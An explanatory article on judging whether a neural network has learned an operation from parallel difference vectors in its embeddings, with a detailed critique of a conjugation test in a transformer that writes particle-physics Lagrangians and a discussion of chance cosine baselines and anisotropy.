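# Testing whether a neural network has learned an abstract symbolic operation

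## What does it mean for a network to have learned an operation?

A neural network that reads or writes symbols turns every input into lists of numbers, and researchers study what it has learned partly by treating those lists as points in space and examining their geometry. One common test concerns operations such as conjugation or inversion, which turn an item into a specific partner. The researcher collects many such pairs, draws an arrow from each item to its partner in this space, and checks whether the arrows are parallel. Parallel arrows suggest, but do not prove, that the network has learned the operation as an abstract rule rather than memorised the pairs. Researchers have applied the test to words, sentences, networks trained on algebra, and a transformer (the network design behind today's large language models) that writes Lagrangians, the formulas particle physicists use to state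 a theory.

The inference from "the arrows are parallel" to "the network has learned the rule" has several steps, and any one of them can fail even when the others hold.

### From symbols to arrows

A token is one symbol in the sequence that a network reads or writes. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In their example, a tokenizer splits the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy into 27 tokens. In a network for mathematics, a token may be a digit, a minus sign or a bracket.

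An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a network represents an input at a given layer and position. An embedding of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the same arithmetic applies to an embedding of 300. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, distinguish static embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector (typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers), from contextual ones, where a word's vector changes with the words around it. Transformers produce contextual embeddings and compute a new vector at every layer. To identify "the embedding" of an item in a transformer, a researcher must therefore choose which layer and position to use and, if the item takes up several tokens, whether to average their vectors or pick one.

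The difference vector of a pair is the embedding of the item minus the embedding of its partner, coordinate by coordinate. Papers on word embeddings call it an offset. To compare two difference vectors u and v, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v on top multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths matters because the raw dot product favours long vectors, as Jurafsky and Martin note.

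Suppose a network used only two numbers per word, and placed "man" at (2, 1), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (6, 2) and "queen" at (5, 5). Then:

- man − woman = (2 − 1, 1 − 3) = (1, −2)
- king − queen = (6 − 5, 2 − 5) = (1, −3)

The dot product is 1 × 1 + (−2) × (−3) = 7. The lengths are √5 ≈ 2.24 and √10 ≈ 3.16, and their product is about 7.07, so the cosine similarity is about 0.99. The two vectors are about 8 degrees apart, although one is about 40% longer. If "uncle" is at (4, 2) and "aunt" is at (6, 3), their difference vector is (−2, −1), and its dot product with (1, −2) is −2 + 2 = 0. In this toy network, the step between uncle and aunt is therefore perpendicular to the step between man and woman.

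### Operations that undo themselves

An operation here is a rule that assigns each item exactly one partner. "Tool used by" is a relation but not an operation, because a farmer uses both a tractor and a plough. Many of the operations that researchers test are involutions, which return the original item when applied twice.

Complex conjugation is the standard example of an involution, an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and conjugation flips the sign of bi. It turns 3 + 2i into 3 − 2i, and applying it again restores 3 + 2i. Negation does the same with ordinary numbers, turning 7 into −7 and −7 back into 7. The rule that swaps "man" and "woman" is an involution on two words, and it can be extended to "king" and "queen" or "uncle" and "aunt".

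Conjugation also shows why someone might expect parallel arrows. If we plot a + bi as the point (a, b), conjugation is a reflection in the horizontal axis, and the difference between a number and its conjugate, (0, 2b), is always vertical. A network whose embeddings were arranged like the complex plane would therefore pass the test perfectly.

An involution doesn't determine which member of a pair is the item and which is the partner, so the sign of the difference vector is arbitrary. For example, conjugation pairs 3 + 2i with 3 − 2i. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4), while subtracting the first from the second gives (0, −4), and these two vectors have a cosine similarity of −1. The researcher must therefore either fix a convention, such as masculine minus feminine, or ignore the sign. Alignment is the degree to which a set of difference vectors lies along one line, and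 where the sign is only a convention, it should be measured by the absolute value of the cosine.

Adding a single vector v can't carry out an involution, because adding it twice moves a point by 2v instead of returning it to the start. If a network computes conjugates by moving points along a shared line, it has to add on one side and subtract on the other. The test also has to exclude items that are their own partners, such as zero under additive inversion and real numbers under conjugation, because their difference vectors have length zero and no direction.

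### From animal analogies to king and queen

The idea of representing a relation between concepts as an arrow between points comes from psychology and predates the networks to which researchers now apply it. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people solve problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" by completing a parallelogram. Each concept is a point, and the ideal answer lies at the same distance and in the same direction from C as B does from A. They predicted that people would favour the option nearest that ideal point.

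Rumelhart and Abrahamson first illustrated the rule with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with coordinates they assigned by hand. Son is at (0, 0, 0) and aunt is at (1, 1, 1), and for "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" the rule gives exactly the coordinates of aunt. They then tested the rule with animals. Nancy Henley had earlier asked people to rate how dissimilar 30 common mammals were, and had turned the ratings into a three-dimensional map. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students 30 analogy problems built from that map, each with four options at increasing distances from the ideal point. The nearest option received 70.9% of first choices and the farthest 4.6%, compared with the 25% each would receive from random guessing.

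Little came of the model for four decades, until Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) applied the same arithmetic to vectors that a neural network had learned from text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In the toy network above, the sum is (6, 2) − (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 4), one unit away from "queen" at (5, 5) and farther from every other word. Countries and capitals behaved similarly, with "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" close to "Rome". However, Jurafsky and Martin add that the search for the closest word has to exclude the three input words, because one of them is usually the closest.

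Part of the appeal was that, as Allen (2022) stresses in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, such embeddings are not trained to produce analogies. Allen also stresses that the parallelogram is only approximate. Word2vec, the best-known program for learning these embeddings, is trained to predict which words occur near each other, and Allen derives the parallelograms from the statistics of those co-occurrences.

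The 1973 model requires two difference vectors to match in both length and direction, but the measure later changed to cosine similarity, which ignores length. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) therefore computed both the cosine and a second score, 1 minus the distance between the two difference vectors. The two scores can differ greatly. In the toy network, man − woman and king − queen have a cosine of 0.99 but lie one unit apart, so their second score is 0, whereas identical vectors would score 1.

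Chen and colleagues checked both scores against human judgment. They chose 30 word pairs for each of ten types of relation and had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how similar the relation in one pair was to the relation in another. The ratings covered all 4,350 comparisons within a type and 1,850 looser ones. The cosine matched the ratings best for relations such as soldier and gun. It failed completely for similar words (car and auto), contrasts (old and young) and what the researchers call non-attributes (fire and cold). The failure on contrasts matters for testing inversion, because turning a word into its opposite is the closest operation on the list to an involution. One plausible reason for the failure is that either word of a contrasting pair could come first, so the sign of the difference vector is close to arbitrary, and the study used the signed cosine. Another is that old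 and young differ in age while hot and cold differ in temperature, and there is no obvious reason why their difference vectors should be parallel. Whatever the cause, people can recognise that two word pairs share a relation even when the pairs' difference vectors do not point the same way.

### Four claims

When someone writes that a network "has learned conjugation" and offers geometry as evidence, the sentence may mean any of four things. In rising order of strength:

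1. Separation. Items and their partners occupy different regions of the embedding space.
2. Shared direction. The difference vectors of the pairs lie along a common direction.
3. Own partner. Moving along that direction leads each item to its own partner, and not merely to somewhere among the partners.
4. Use. The network relies on that direction to produce its output.

The claims are ordered by how much information each gives about the operation, but they do not form a strict chain of implications. For example, parallel arrows can join two groups that overlap. If "man" and "king" sit at 0 and 5 along a line, and "woman" and "queen" at 2 and 7, the arrows from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are identical, yet no single cut separates the masculine words from the feminine ones.

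Separation is the easiest property for a network to acquire. A network that must treat masculine and feminine nouns differently will tend to represent them in separate regions, whether or not it represents which masculine noun goes with which feminine noun. If the two regions are far apart compared with their width, all vectors from one to the other will point in roughly the same direction, because they cross the same gap.

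That is also why the gap between a shared direction and the own-partner claim is easy to miss. In a second toy network, "man" is at (0, 0), "king" at (0, 1), "woman" at (10, 1) and "queen" at (10, 0). The true difference vectors are man − woman = (−10, −1) and king − queen = (−10, 1), with a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. The average step from the masculine words to the feminine ones is (10, 0), which takes "man" to "queen" and "king" to "woman". The direction therefore separates the two classes but gives the wrong partner for every word, even though the high cosine looks like excellent evidence for a learned gender swap. Incorrectly pairing "man" with "queen" and "king" with "woman" raises the cosine to 1.

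A plot of cosine similarities tests only the claim that the difference vectors share a direction. It usually shows the cosine between every two difference vectors in the set, so 100 pairs give 4,950 values. Values clustered near 1 mean that the vectors are nearly parallel, though how close to 1 counts as impressive depends on what unrelated pairs would give. The plot doesn't show where each vector ends, which is what the own-partner claim is about, or what the network outputs. The king-and-queen arithmetic finds the word nearest to the predicted point, so it is an imperfect test of the own-partner claim.

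Use differs from the other three claims, which describe where the vectors lie and which an observer can establish without knowing what the network does next. In word2vec, for example, an observer can find a usable step from "king" to "queen" by doing arithmetic on the vectors. But the network's training task is to judge whether two words are likely to occur near each other, which does not require turning a word into its feminine counterpart. In a transformer, too, later layers may ignore a direction that shows up clearly at an earlier one. To find out whether the network uses the direction, a researcher has to intervene by changing the vector along it while the network runs and checking whether the output changes to match.

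A network that writes the correct conjugate every time has in one sense learned conjugation, but its accuracy establishes none of the four claims. Suppose a network gives each of 200 symbols a random vector and has memorised which symbol to write in reply to each vector. It answers every question about those 100 pairs correctly, yet its items and partners lie mixed together, its difference vectors point in unrelated directions, and there is no common direction for it to use. Testing on new items would reveal the memorisation, because the network has no stored reply for them. But a network that passed this harder test might still copy the input token by token and flip one sign, without ever forming a vector for the partner as a whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, starts from the same gap between performance and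 mechanism. It asks whether the success of language models on language tasks reflects linguistic abstraction or a reliance on surface statistical patterns.

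## How was conjugation tested in a model that writes particle-physics equations?

Koay, Enberg and colleagues, in *Generating particle physics Lagrangians with transformers* (2025), trained a transformer to write the equations of particle theories and then searched its embeddings for a shared direction of conjugation. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, the cosine similarities peak where they should if the model had learned the operation. In the July 2025 revision, the results for the same model are more complicated, but the researchers largely kept their conclusion.

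### Lagrangians, fields and conjugates

A Lagrangian is the expression from which physicists derive a theory's equations of motion. In particle physics it is a sum of terms, most of which are products of fields. A field is the mathematical object that represents one kind of particle, such as the electron. Some terms describe how a single kind of particle moves, and others describe how several kinds interact.

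Every field has labels that determine how it behaves under the symmetries of the theory. The model works with five:

- Spin is 0 for scalar fields, such as the Higgs field, and 1/2 for fermions, such as electrons and quarks.
- Helicity applies only to fermions. It is −1/2 for left-handed fields and 1/2 for right-handed ones.
- The SU(3) label concerns the strong force, which acts on a property called colour. A field can be a triplet (3), an antitriplet (3̄) or a singlet (1), which the symmetry leaves alone.
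- The SU(2) label concerns the weak force and can be 1, 2 or 3.
- Hypercharge, the U(1) label, is an ordinary number such as 1/3 or −2.

A term may enter the Lagrangian only if the labels of its fields cancel. Hypercharges cancel when they add up to zero. For example, the term that couples the up quark to the Higgs field has hypercharges of −1/3, −1 and 4/3. For SU(3), a triplet can cancel an antitriplet but not another triplet. The Lagrangian for a given list of fields contains exactly the permitted terms, so the task has a definite right answer.

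Conjugating a field flips the sign of its hypercharge, turns a triplet into an antitriplet, and turns a left-handed fermion into a right-handed one. Spin stays the same, and so does the SU(2) label, because each SU(2) representation is equivalent to its own conjugate. Conjugating twice restores the original field, so conjugation is an involution. Physicists choose largely by convention which of the two to call "the field" and which to call its conjugate.

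Conjugation is central to the model's task. A field and its conjugate have opposite labels, which always cancel, so the simplest permitted terms pair the two. One such term is the kinetic term, which describes how a particle moves. Every field needs one, so the network is trained to write conjugates in every example. But the training only rewards correct output tokens, and doesn't require the embeddings of a field and its conjugate to differ in any particular direction.

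### The model and its training

The model is a BART, a transformer with two halves. The encoder reads the whole list of fields at once and turns each token into a vector, and the decoder writes the Lagrangian one token at a time. Each half has 12 layers, each embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the network has about 357 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Koay and colleagues trained it from scratch, without pretraining on other text, so any structure in its embeddings comes from the Lagrangians and the notation the researchers chose for them.

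The training set held about 280,000 Lagrangians with one to six fields each. To generate them, the researchers used AutoEFT, a program that finds the permitted interactions, and wrote their own code for the remaining terms. They drew hypercharges with numerators from −9 to 9 and denominators from 1 to 9, which gives 111 different values when reduced to lowest terms. With three SU(3) labels, three SU(2) labels and three types of particle (scalar, left-handed fermion and right-handed fermion), there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 111 = 2,997 possible fields.

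About a quarter of the training examples, roughly 70,000, had only one field, so each of the 2,997 possible fields appeared alone about 23 times on average. The conjugation test uses these same fields, so even a perfect result would not show whether the network had learned a general rule or learned each case separately.

The researchers also trained a second network on data in which the listed fields had only positive hypercharges. They applied the conjugation test only to the first network, for which both members of a pair are ordinary inputs. The second would have been an interesting comparison because it had far less training in reading conjugates. They tested only one training run, so it is unclear whether retraining the network would produce the same geometry.

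The first network writes Lagrangians well. On about 32,000 new examples drawn in the same way as its training data, 93.4% of its answers had every term right and none added. On a larger test set that also included the second network's kind of data, 92.0% did. It did worse on the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, even in a simplified form with one generation of matter, where it tended to miss four of the six terms that couple the Higgs field to fermions.

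A separate experiment is more informative about conjugation. The training data gave every hypercharge in lowest terms, so 1/2 never appeared as 2/4. The researchers gave the network 1,404 single fields with unreduced hypercharges, and it wrote all 1,404 Lagrangians perfectly. It can therefore write the conjugate of a field whose hypercharge is in an unfamiliar form. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% when it was given two such fields together, and to 28.8% with six.

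Koay and colleagues attribute the contrast to the arithmetic that different terms require. In mass terms and most terms with four fields, the hypercharges cancel in pairs, as in a − a + b − b = 0, so the network only has to match them. In terms with three fields, it has to find three hypercharges that sum to zero, a + b + c = 0, and the researchers think it probably memorised the combinations that work. Matching requires only copying the digits and adding or removing a minus sign, so the perfect score on single fields does not show how the network represents conjugates.

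### A fermion and its conjugate in tokens

The model's vocabulary has 39 tokens, including the ten digits, a minus sign, a slash and names such as SPIN and SU3. An input field starts with the token FIELD, followed by its spin, its SU(3), SU(2) and U(1) labels, and its helicity. The notation leaves out labels that have no effect, so a field without colour has no SU3 token and one with zero hypercharge has no U1 token.

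In the Lagrangians it writes, the network also gives each field an identification number and marks conjugates with the token DAGGER. The inputs contain neither, so an input field and its conjugate differ only in their labels.

The researchers' documentation for the public release, *BART-Lagrangian* on Hugging Face, includes a sample input with a left-handed fermion. Its SU(3), SU(2) and U(1) labels are 3, 2 and 1/3, the same as those of the left-handed quarks in the Standard Model. The table compares this field with its conjugate slot by slot. A slot is the place in the token sequence that holds a given property.

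| Slot | Field | Conjugate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of field | FIELD | FIELD | None |
| Spin | SPIN 1 / 2 | SPIN 1 / 2 | None |
| SU(3) | SU3 3 | SU3 − 3 | Minus sign added |
| SU(2) | SU2 2 | SU2 2 | None |
| Hypercharge | U1 1 / 3 | U1 − 1 / 3 | Minus sign added |
| Helicity | HEL − 1 / 2 | HEL 1 / 2 | Minus sign removed |

The field is written in 18 tokens and its conjugate in 19. The surface edit, the change that turns the first token sequence into the second, adds two minus signs and removes one.

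Scalars need fewer changes because they have no helicity. The Higgs field is FIELD SPIN 0 SU2 2 U1 1, and its conjugate, FIELD SPIN 0 SU2 2 U1 − 1, adds one minus sign. Scalar pairs differ by one or two minus signs, while fermion pairs differ by one to three, always including one in the helicity slot. Because conjugation changes only minus signs, the network might have learned something about minus signs rather than about physics. The researchers ran controls for this possibility in both versions.

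Three of the 2,997 fields cannot be used in the test because they are their own conjugates. These are the scalars with no colour and no hypercharge, one for each SU(2) label. The other fields form 999 fermion pairs and 498 scalar pairs.

### From tokens to difference vectors

For the test, the network reads one field at a time, between a start marker and an end marker. The 18-token quark field thus produces 20 vectors in each encoder layer. In the revised version, the researchers specify that they use only the vector at the start marker in the last layer. In the first version, they specify the layer but not the position.

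The start marker is a reasonable choice because the encoder can bring information from all the tokens that follow into its vector. The marker is the same for every field, so differences between its vectors can come only from those tokens. However, the decoder can read all 20 vectors, so it may not rely on a direction at the start marker.

The researchers subtracted the vector of each field's conjugate from the field's own vector, then calculated the cosine similarity between every two difference vectors. They took the absolute value because the sign depends on which member of a conjugate pair is treated as "the field", and that choice is arbitrary.

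Both versions state the criteria for success in advance. A peak near 1 for the conjugate pairs would indicate a preferred axis, and a flat distribution for randomly paired fields would confirm that the peak is not a general feature of the embedding space.

For this comparison, the researchers drew random pairs of fields and calculated the absolute cosines in the same way. The revised version adds a second comparison, using random strings of vocabulary tokens, each no longer than the longest field. Most of these strings are nonsense, so they indicate what the network does with inputs that don't describe a field.

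### What the two versions found

In the January version, the researchers first reduced the embeddings to three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps nearby points close together but doesn't preserve the directions between points. The result met both conditions. The values for conjugate pairs peaked near 1, while those for random pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers wrote that this suggested the model had learned conjugation as a specific transformation in the embedding space.

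The July version no longer mentions t-SNE in this test, and its distributions look different:

| Difference vectors compared | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate pairs, all fields | Peak near 1 | Peaks near 0 and 0.8 |
| Conjugate pairs, fermions only | – | Peak near 1 |
| Conjugate pairs, scalars only | – | No strong axis |
| Random fields | Flat | Broad plateau |
| Random token strings | – | Sharp peak at 0 |

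A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so many pairs of conjugation vectors in the revised test are roughly aligned, while many others are close to perpendicular. The fermions meet the researchers' own standard, but the full set of fields doesn't.

If the test includes every possible pair once, there are 1,497 difference vectors and about 1.12 million comparisons between them. Around 44% of these compare two fermion pairs, another 44% compare a fermion pair with a scalar pair, and only 11% compare two scalar pairs. Comparisons between scalar pairs are therefore too few to explain much of the overall distribution's peak near 0. The rest of the peak must come from comparisons of scalar pairs with fermion pairs, or of fermion pairs with each other. Either would count against a single axis for conjugation in general.

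Koay and colleagues attribute the split partly to helicity, which changes in every fermion pair and in no scalar pair, and they examine separate axes for helicity, colour and hypercharge in an appendix. Their explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the fermion result. Every fermion pair has one left-handed and one right-handed member, and in the researchers' map of the embeddings, left-handed and right-handed fermions occupy separate parts of one cluster. A wide gap between these groups could produce the peak whichever left-handed and right-handed fermions are paired, as with the masculine and feminine words in the second toy network. The peak therefore doesn't show that the shared direction leads from each fermion to its own conjugate.

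Scalars are a useful check because conjugation changes only their colour and hypercharge. If the network represented "reverse all the labels" as a single direction, that direction should appear for scalars too. Their weaker result suggests that the network has no such direction, at least at the start marker. It could still represent the rule in some other way, and it writes the conjugates of scalars correctly.

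In the July version, the cosines for random token strings peak sharply at 0, whereas those for random fields are spread broadly between 0 and 1. The researchers expected this difference because real fields have structure that random strings lack. Two unrelated pairs of fields can therefore have a high cosine without sharing an operation, so random fields are the relevant baseline for the conjugate pairs, and a much harder one to beat than random strings. It is difficult to judge how far the conjugate pairs exceed this baseline, because both versions describe the shapes and peaks of the distributions without giving averages or the share of values above a threshold.

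In both versions, the researchers say many values are far from 1 because fields take part in relationships other than conjugation, such as differences in hypercharge. They add that the vectors for a given relation are not perfectly aligned in language models either. This is a good reason to expect values of 0.8 or 0.9 instead of 1, but it is less convincing for a peak near 0, where the vectors are perpendicular and have no direction in common.

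The revision is the better study because it specifies the vector, adds a second comparison and reports the weaker result for scalars. The wording of the conclusions changed less than the evidence. In the body of the July version, the researchers still write that the model "successfully learned the concept of conjugation", and add that it has a specific axis for fermions. In the abstract, which is the same in both versions, they write that the model has "internalized" conjugation operations and do not mention fermions.

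### Review and later work

Koay and colleagues submitted the revised version to the journal SciPost Physics on 2 July 2025. The journal's submission page lists the paper as "in refereeing" and has one report, dated 24 August 2025. In it, an anonymous referee asked for minor revisions and rated the paper's validity, significance and originality as high.

The referee praised how the paper quantifies "abstract similarity" but did not specifically discuss the conjugation test. Most of the referee's questions are about physics and the training data, such as which assumptions the method builds in and what fraction of all possible Lagrangians the training set contains. The referee did not object to the choice of vector, the random comparisons or the difference between fermions and scalars. The favourable rating is therefore weak evidence for the claim about conjugation.

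In December 2025, Koay, Enberg and Moretti repeated the claim in *BART-L*, the abstract of a talk. They described the model as having internalised conjugation "despite not being explicitly trained" for it. This is true in the sense that no part of the training rewards a particular geometry. But the network had to write a conjugate for every field in its training data, so its ability to handle conjugates is not surprising in itself.

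By May 2026 the group had begun using activation steering, which changes the network's internal vectors while it runs. In a computing project description titled *Refining Transformers for Structured Equation Generation in Physics*, Camargo-Molina (2026) reported that steering worked well and that the model "clearly contains useful internal structure". Camargo-Molina also judged the model and its dataset too limited for a clean study, and planned larger and more controlled models to separate genuine physics from artefacts of training, a problem the fermion result leaves open. This assessment is more cautious than the 2025 abstract.

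The group presented its steering results, *Steering in Theory Space* (Koay, Favero and Krippendorf, 2026), in Heidelberg in August 2026. They built steering vectors from small sets of contrasting examples and used them to move the model from one kind of theory to another, for example from Lagrangians that violate charge conservation to ones that respect it. They found directions for several changes of label, including one that turns scalars into fermions. They also reported failures, which they associate with the limited size of the model and the dataset. Unlike cosine similarities, steering experiments can show whether the network uses a direction. The directions they found may include one that turns a triplet into an antitriplet, a change of label that is part of conjugation, but the abstract of the talk does not mention conjugation.

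## How much alignment would chance produce?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two conjugation vectors is evidence of a shared direction only if unrelated vectors rarely reach it. How often they do depends mainly on the number of dimensions. Two random directions have an absolute cosine above 0.8 about 41% of the time in a plane, but practically never in 1,024 dimensions. Embeddings with 1,024 coordinates can still produce high cosines by chance, because the differences between them may lie almost entirely along a few directions.

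### Random directions in d dimensions

Suppose the first vector points from the center of a sphere of radius 1 to its north pole, and the second is equally likely to end anywhere on the surface. The cosine c between them is the height of the second vector's endpoint above the plane of the equator, so the distribution of cosines depends on how much of the surface lies at each height.

On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, a thin band at height c is a ring of radius √(1 − c²), which shrinks towards the pole. But the surface also flattens out there, so a band of a given height is wider by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). The smaller ring and the wider band cancel exactly, and every height is equally likely. In d dimensions the ring becomes a sphere of d − 2 dimensions, whose size is proportional to (1 − c²)^((d − 2)/2), while the band widens by the same factor as before. Multiplying size by width gives:

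density of c ∝ (1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2)

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the same density with its constant, Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)). Here Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

The cosine c is one of the d coordinates of the second vector. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1 and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so c² averages 1/d and the standard deviation of c is 1/√d.

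| Dimensions | Most common absolute cosine | Standard deviation of c | Absolute cosines above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Near 1 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 3 | All equally common | 0.58 | 20% |
| 5 | Near 0 | 0.45 | 5.6% |
| 10 | Near 0 | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | Near 0 | 0.031 (1/32) | Fewer than 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

In a plane, absolute cosines pile up near 1 even though all angles are equally likely, because the cosine changes slowly near 0 degrees. Two lines have an absolute cosine above 0.8 whenever the angle between them is less than about 37 degrees, which is true of 41% of random pairs.

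A cosine value can't be interpreted without knowing the dimension. For random vectors, a cosine of 0.2 in 1,024 dimensions is more than six standard deviations from zero, while in three dimensions the absolute cosine exceeds 0.9 one time in ten.

If a researcher picks out the largest cosine, the number of comparisons also matters. Cai and colleagues calculate that the largest cosine among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions can reach about 0.6 by chance. For 1,497 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the size of the full conjugation test, their formula gives about 0.16.

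These results also affect how to read the Lagrangian study. Koay and colleagues expected a flat distribution for randomly paired fields, which is what chance gives in the three dimensions of the January version. But in 1,024 dimensions, random directions give a narrow spike at 0, so a flat distribution is a sign of strong structure.

### Effective dimension

The formula assumes that vectors spread equally in all directions. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) tested the formula on GloVe, a set of static word embeddings with 300 coordinates. They first whitened the embeddings, shifting the average to zero and rescaling the space so that every direction had the same variance. Across 10,000 random pairs, 1 divided by the variance of the cosines was 309.7, close to the expected 300. They add that without the rescaling,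 the variance should be larger than 1/d, and its inverse then gives an effective dimension.

A common way to calculate an effective dimension is the participation ratio. It starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the vectors along their principal directions, the perpendicular axes that a principal component analysis finds:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If three coordinates each have variance 1, the participation ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, it falls to 10²/66, or about 1.5, even though there are still three coordinates. A single dominant direction also lowers the ratio in a large space. If one of 1,024 directions holds half the total variance and the others share the rest equally, the ratio is about 4.

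The participation ratio (PR) predicts the size of chance cosines. For independent vectors with an average of zero and equal lengths, the mean squared cosine is exactly 1/PR. With a participation ratio of 4, a typical chance cosine is therefore around 0.5, compared with 0.03 for evenly spread vectors. Random directions in four dimensions have the same mean squared cosine, but the full distribution of their cosines can have a different shape. The 1/PR relation is also less accurate when the vectors have very unequal lengths.

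Small samples make the effective dimension look too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that when a researcher has P inputs and can read every coordinate of the network, the usual estimate follows roughly

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/true value

With 100 inputs and a true value of 100, the estimate comes out at 50. The usual calculation is biased because it also compares each vector with itself, and Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over distinct inputs. On hidden layers of the language model Llama 3, the uncorrected estimate was far too low when they used a tenth of their 483 sentences. A researcher with only a few dozen pairs could therefore overestimate how much of the alignment chance explains.

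### Anisotropy in language models

Embeddings are anisotropic when they are spread unevenly across directions. This can happen in two ways, with very different effects on difference vectors. A common shift moves the whole cloud of embeddings away from the origin, so all the vectors point roughly the same way. Concentrated variance means the cloud is stretched along a few directions, wherever its centre is.

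The common shift can be large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports how far the average vectors of different tokens lie from their common centre in GPT-2, an early language model. This distance is around 0.8 times the distance from the centre to the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. If the tokens' deviations from the centre are perpendicular to the shift and to each other, the cosine between two tokens is 1/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of the two distances. Tokens that share only the shift would then have a cosine of about 0.61 in the early and middle layers and about 0.92 in the last layer.

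Subtracting the average vector removes the effect. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) finds that in Pythia-160m, another small language model, the mean cosine between the centres of clusters of internal vectors is 0.362 before subtraction and 0.002 after. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between the vectors for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and subtracts a separate random baseline for each model and layer before making comparisons.

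The shift appears even before a network's first layer. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports the cosines between input embeddings in several models with 1,024 coordinates, the same number as the Lagrangian model. The mean cosine is 0.116 in t5-large, 0.299 in bert-large-uncased and 0.324 in roberta-large, while random directions would average 0. The standard deviations range from 0.047 to 0.100, about 1.5 to 3 times the 0.031 expected by chance.

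Models with the same high average cosine can differ in how concentrated their variance is. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports mean cosines between random internal vectors of 0.86 to 0.99 across 21 language models. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both reached 0.99, but two principal directions held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 to reach the same share. Random differences could therefore lie close to a plane in Qwen3-8B and spread over thousands of directions in OPT-6.7B.

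Much of the concentration comes from a few coordinates with very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two principal directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while it took hundreds in models whose values grew gradually.

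Anisotropy can hide alignment as well as produce it, because low-variance directions can carry information even when the effective dimension is low. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers where two directions held nearly all the variance, classifiers using only those two directions did no better than guessing, while classifiers using the rest of the space were 96 to 99% accurate. An operation could likewise have a clean direction among the low-variance coordinates that barely affects the cosines because a few large coordinates dominate them.

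### What subtraction removes

The conjugation test compares differences between embeddings, and subtraction cancels any shift they share. If two embeddings are m + a and m + b, where m is the shift, their difference is a − b. A mean cosine of 0.99 between embeddings is therefore no reason to expect a high cosine between difference vectors.

Subtracting embeddings does not remove concentrated variance. If a and b are independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of a − b along every direction is twice that of a single embedding. Doubling all the λ's leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so differences between random items are as concentrated as the items themselves. Subtraction also does not remove a shift that differs between two classes, so a gap between left-handed and right-handed fermions can align the difference vectors that run from one class to the other.

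*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracts directions for negation in different languages and compares them. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, the mean cosines were 0.960 and 0.965, which would look like excellent evidence for one shared direction. But single coordinates with huge values dominated the lengths of these vectors and substantially inflated the cosines, so the researchers set those coordinates to zero before comparing the directions. In the Qwen and Llama models they studied, removing the largest coordinate changed the mean cosine by at most 0.002. This check takes little compute, and its result is hard to predict without running it.

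### Pairs that share an item

Difference vectors can also align because they have an endpoint in common. Take three independent points x, y and z from the same cloud, and compare x − y with x − z. Measured from the centre of the cloud, the dot product is

(x − y) · (x − z) = x·x − x·z − x·y + y·z

The last three terms average zero because the points are independent, which leaves the average squared length of x. Each difference vector has twice that average squared length because it combines the variation of two points. The cosine is therefore about 0.5 even though the points are unrelated. In high dimensions, the cosine is almost always close to 0.5 because three random points form a nearly equilateral triangle, with angles of about 60 degrees.

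In low dimensions the individual values vary widely, but the average stays high. The cosines of a triangle's three angles add up to between 1 and 1.5, so the expected cosine at a shared point is between 1/3 and 1/2 in any dimension. If the shared item comes first in one difference and second in the other, the cosine changes sign, and taking the absolute value undoes the change.

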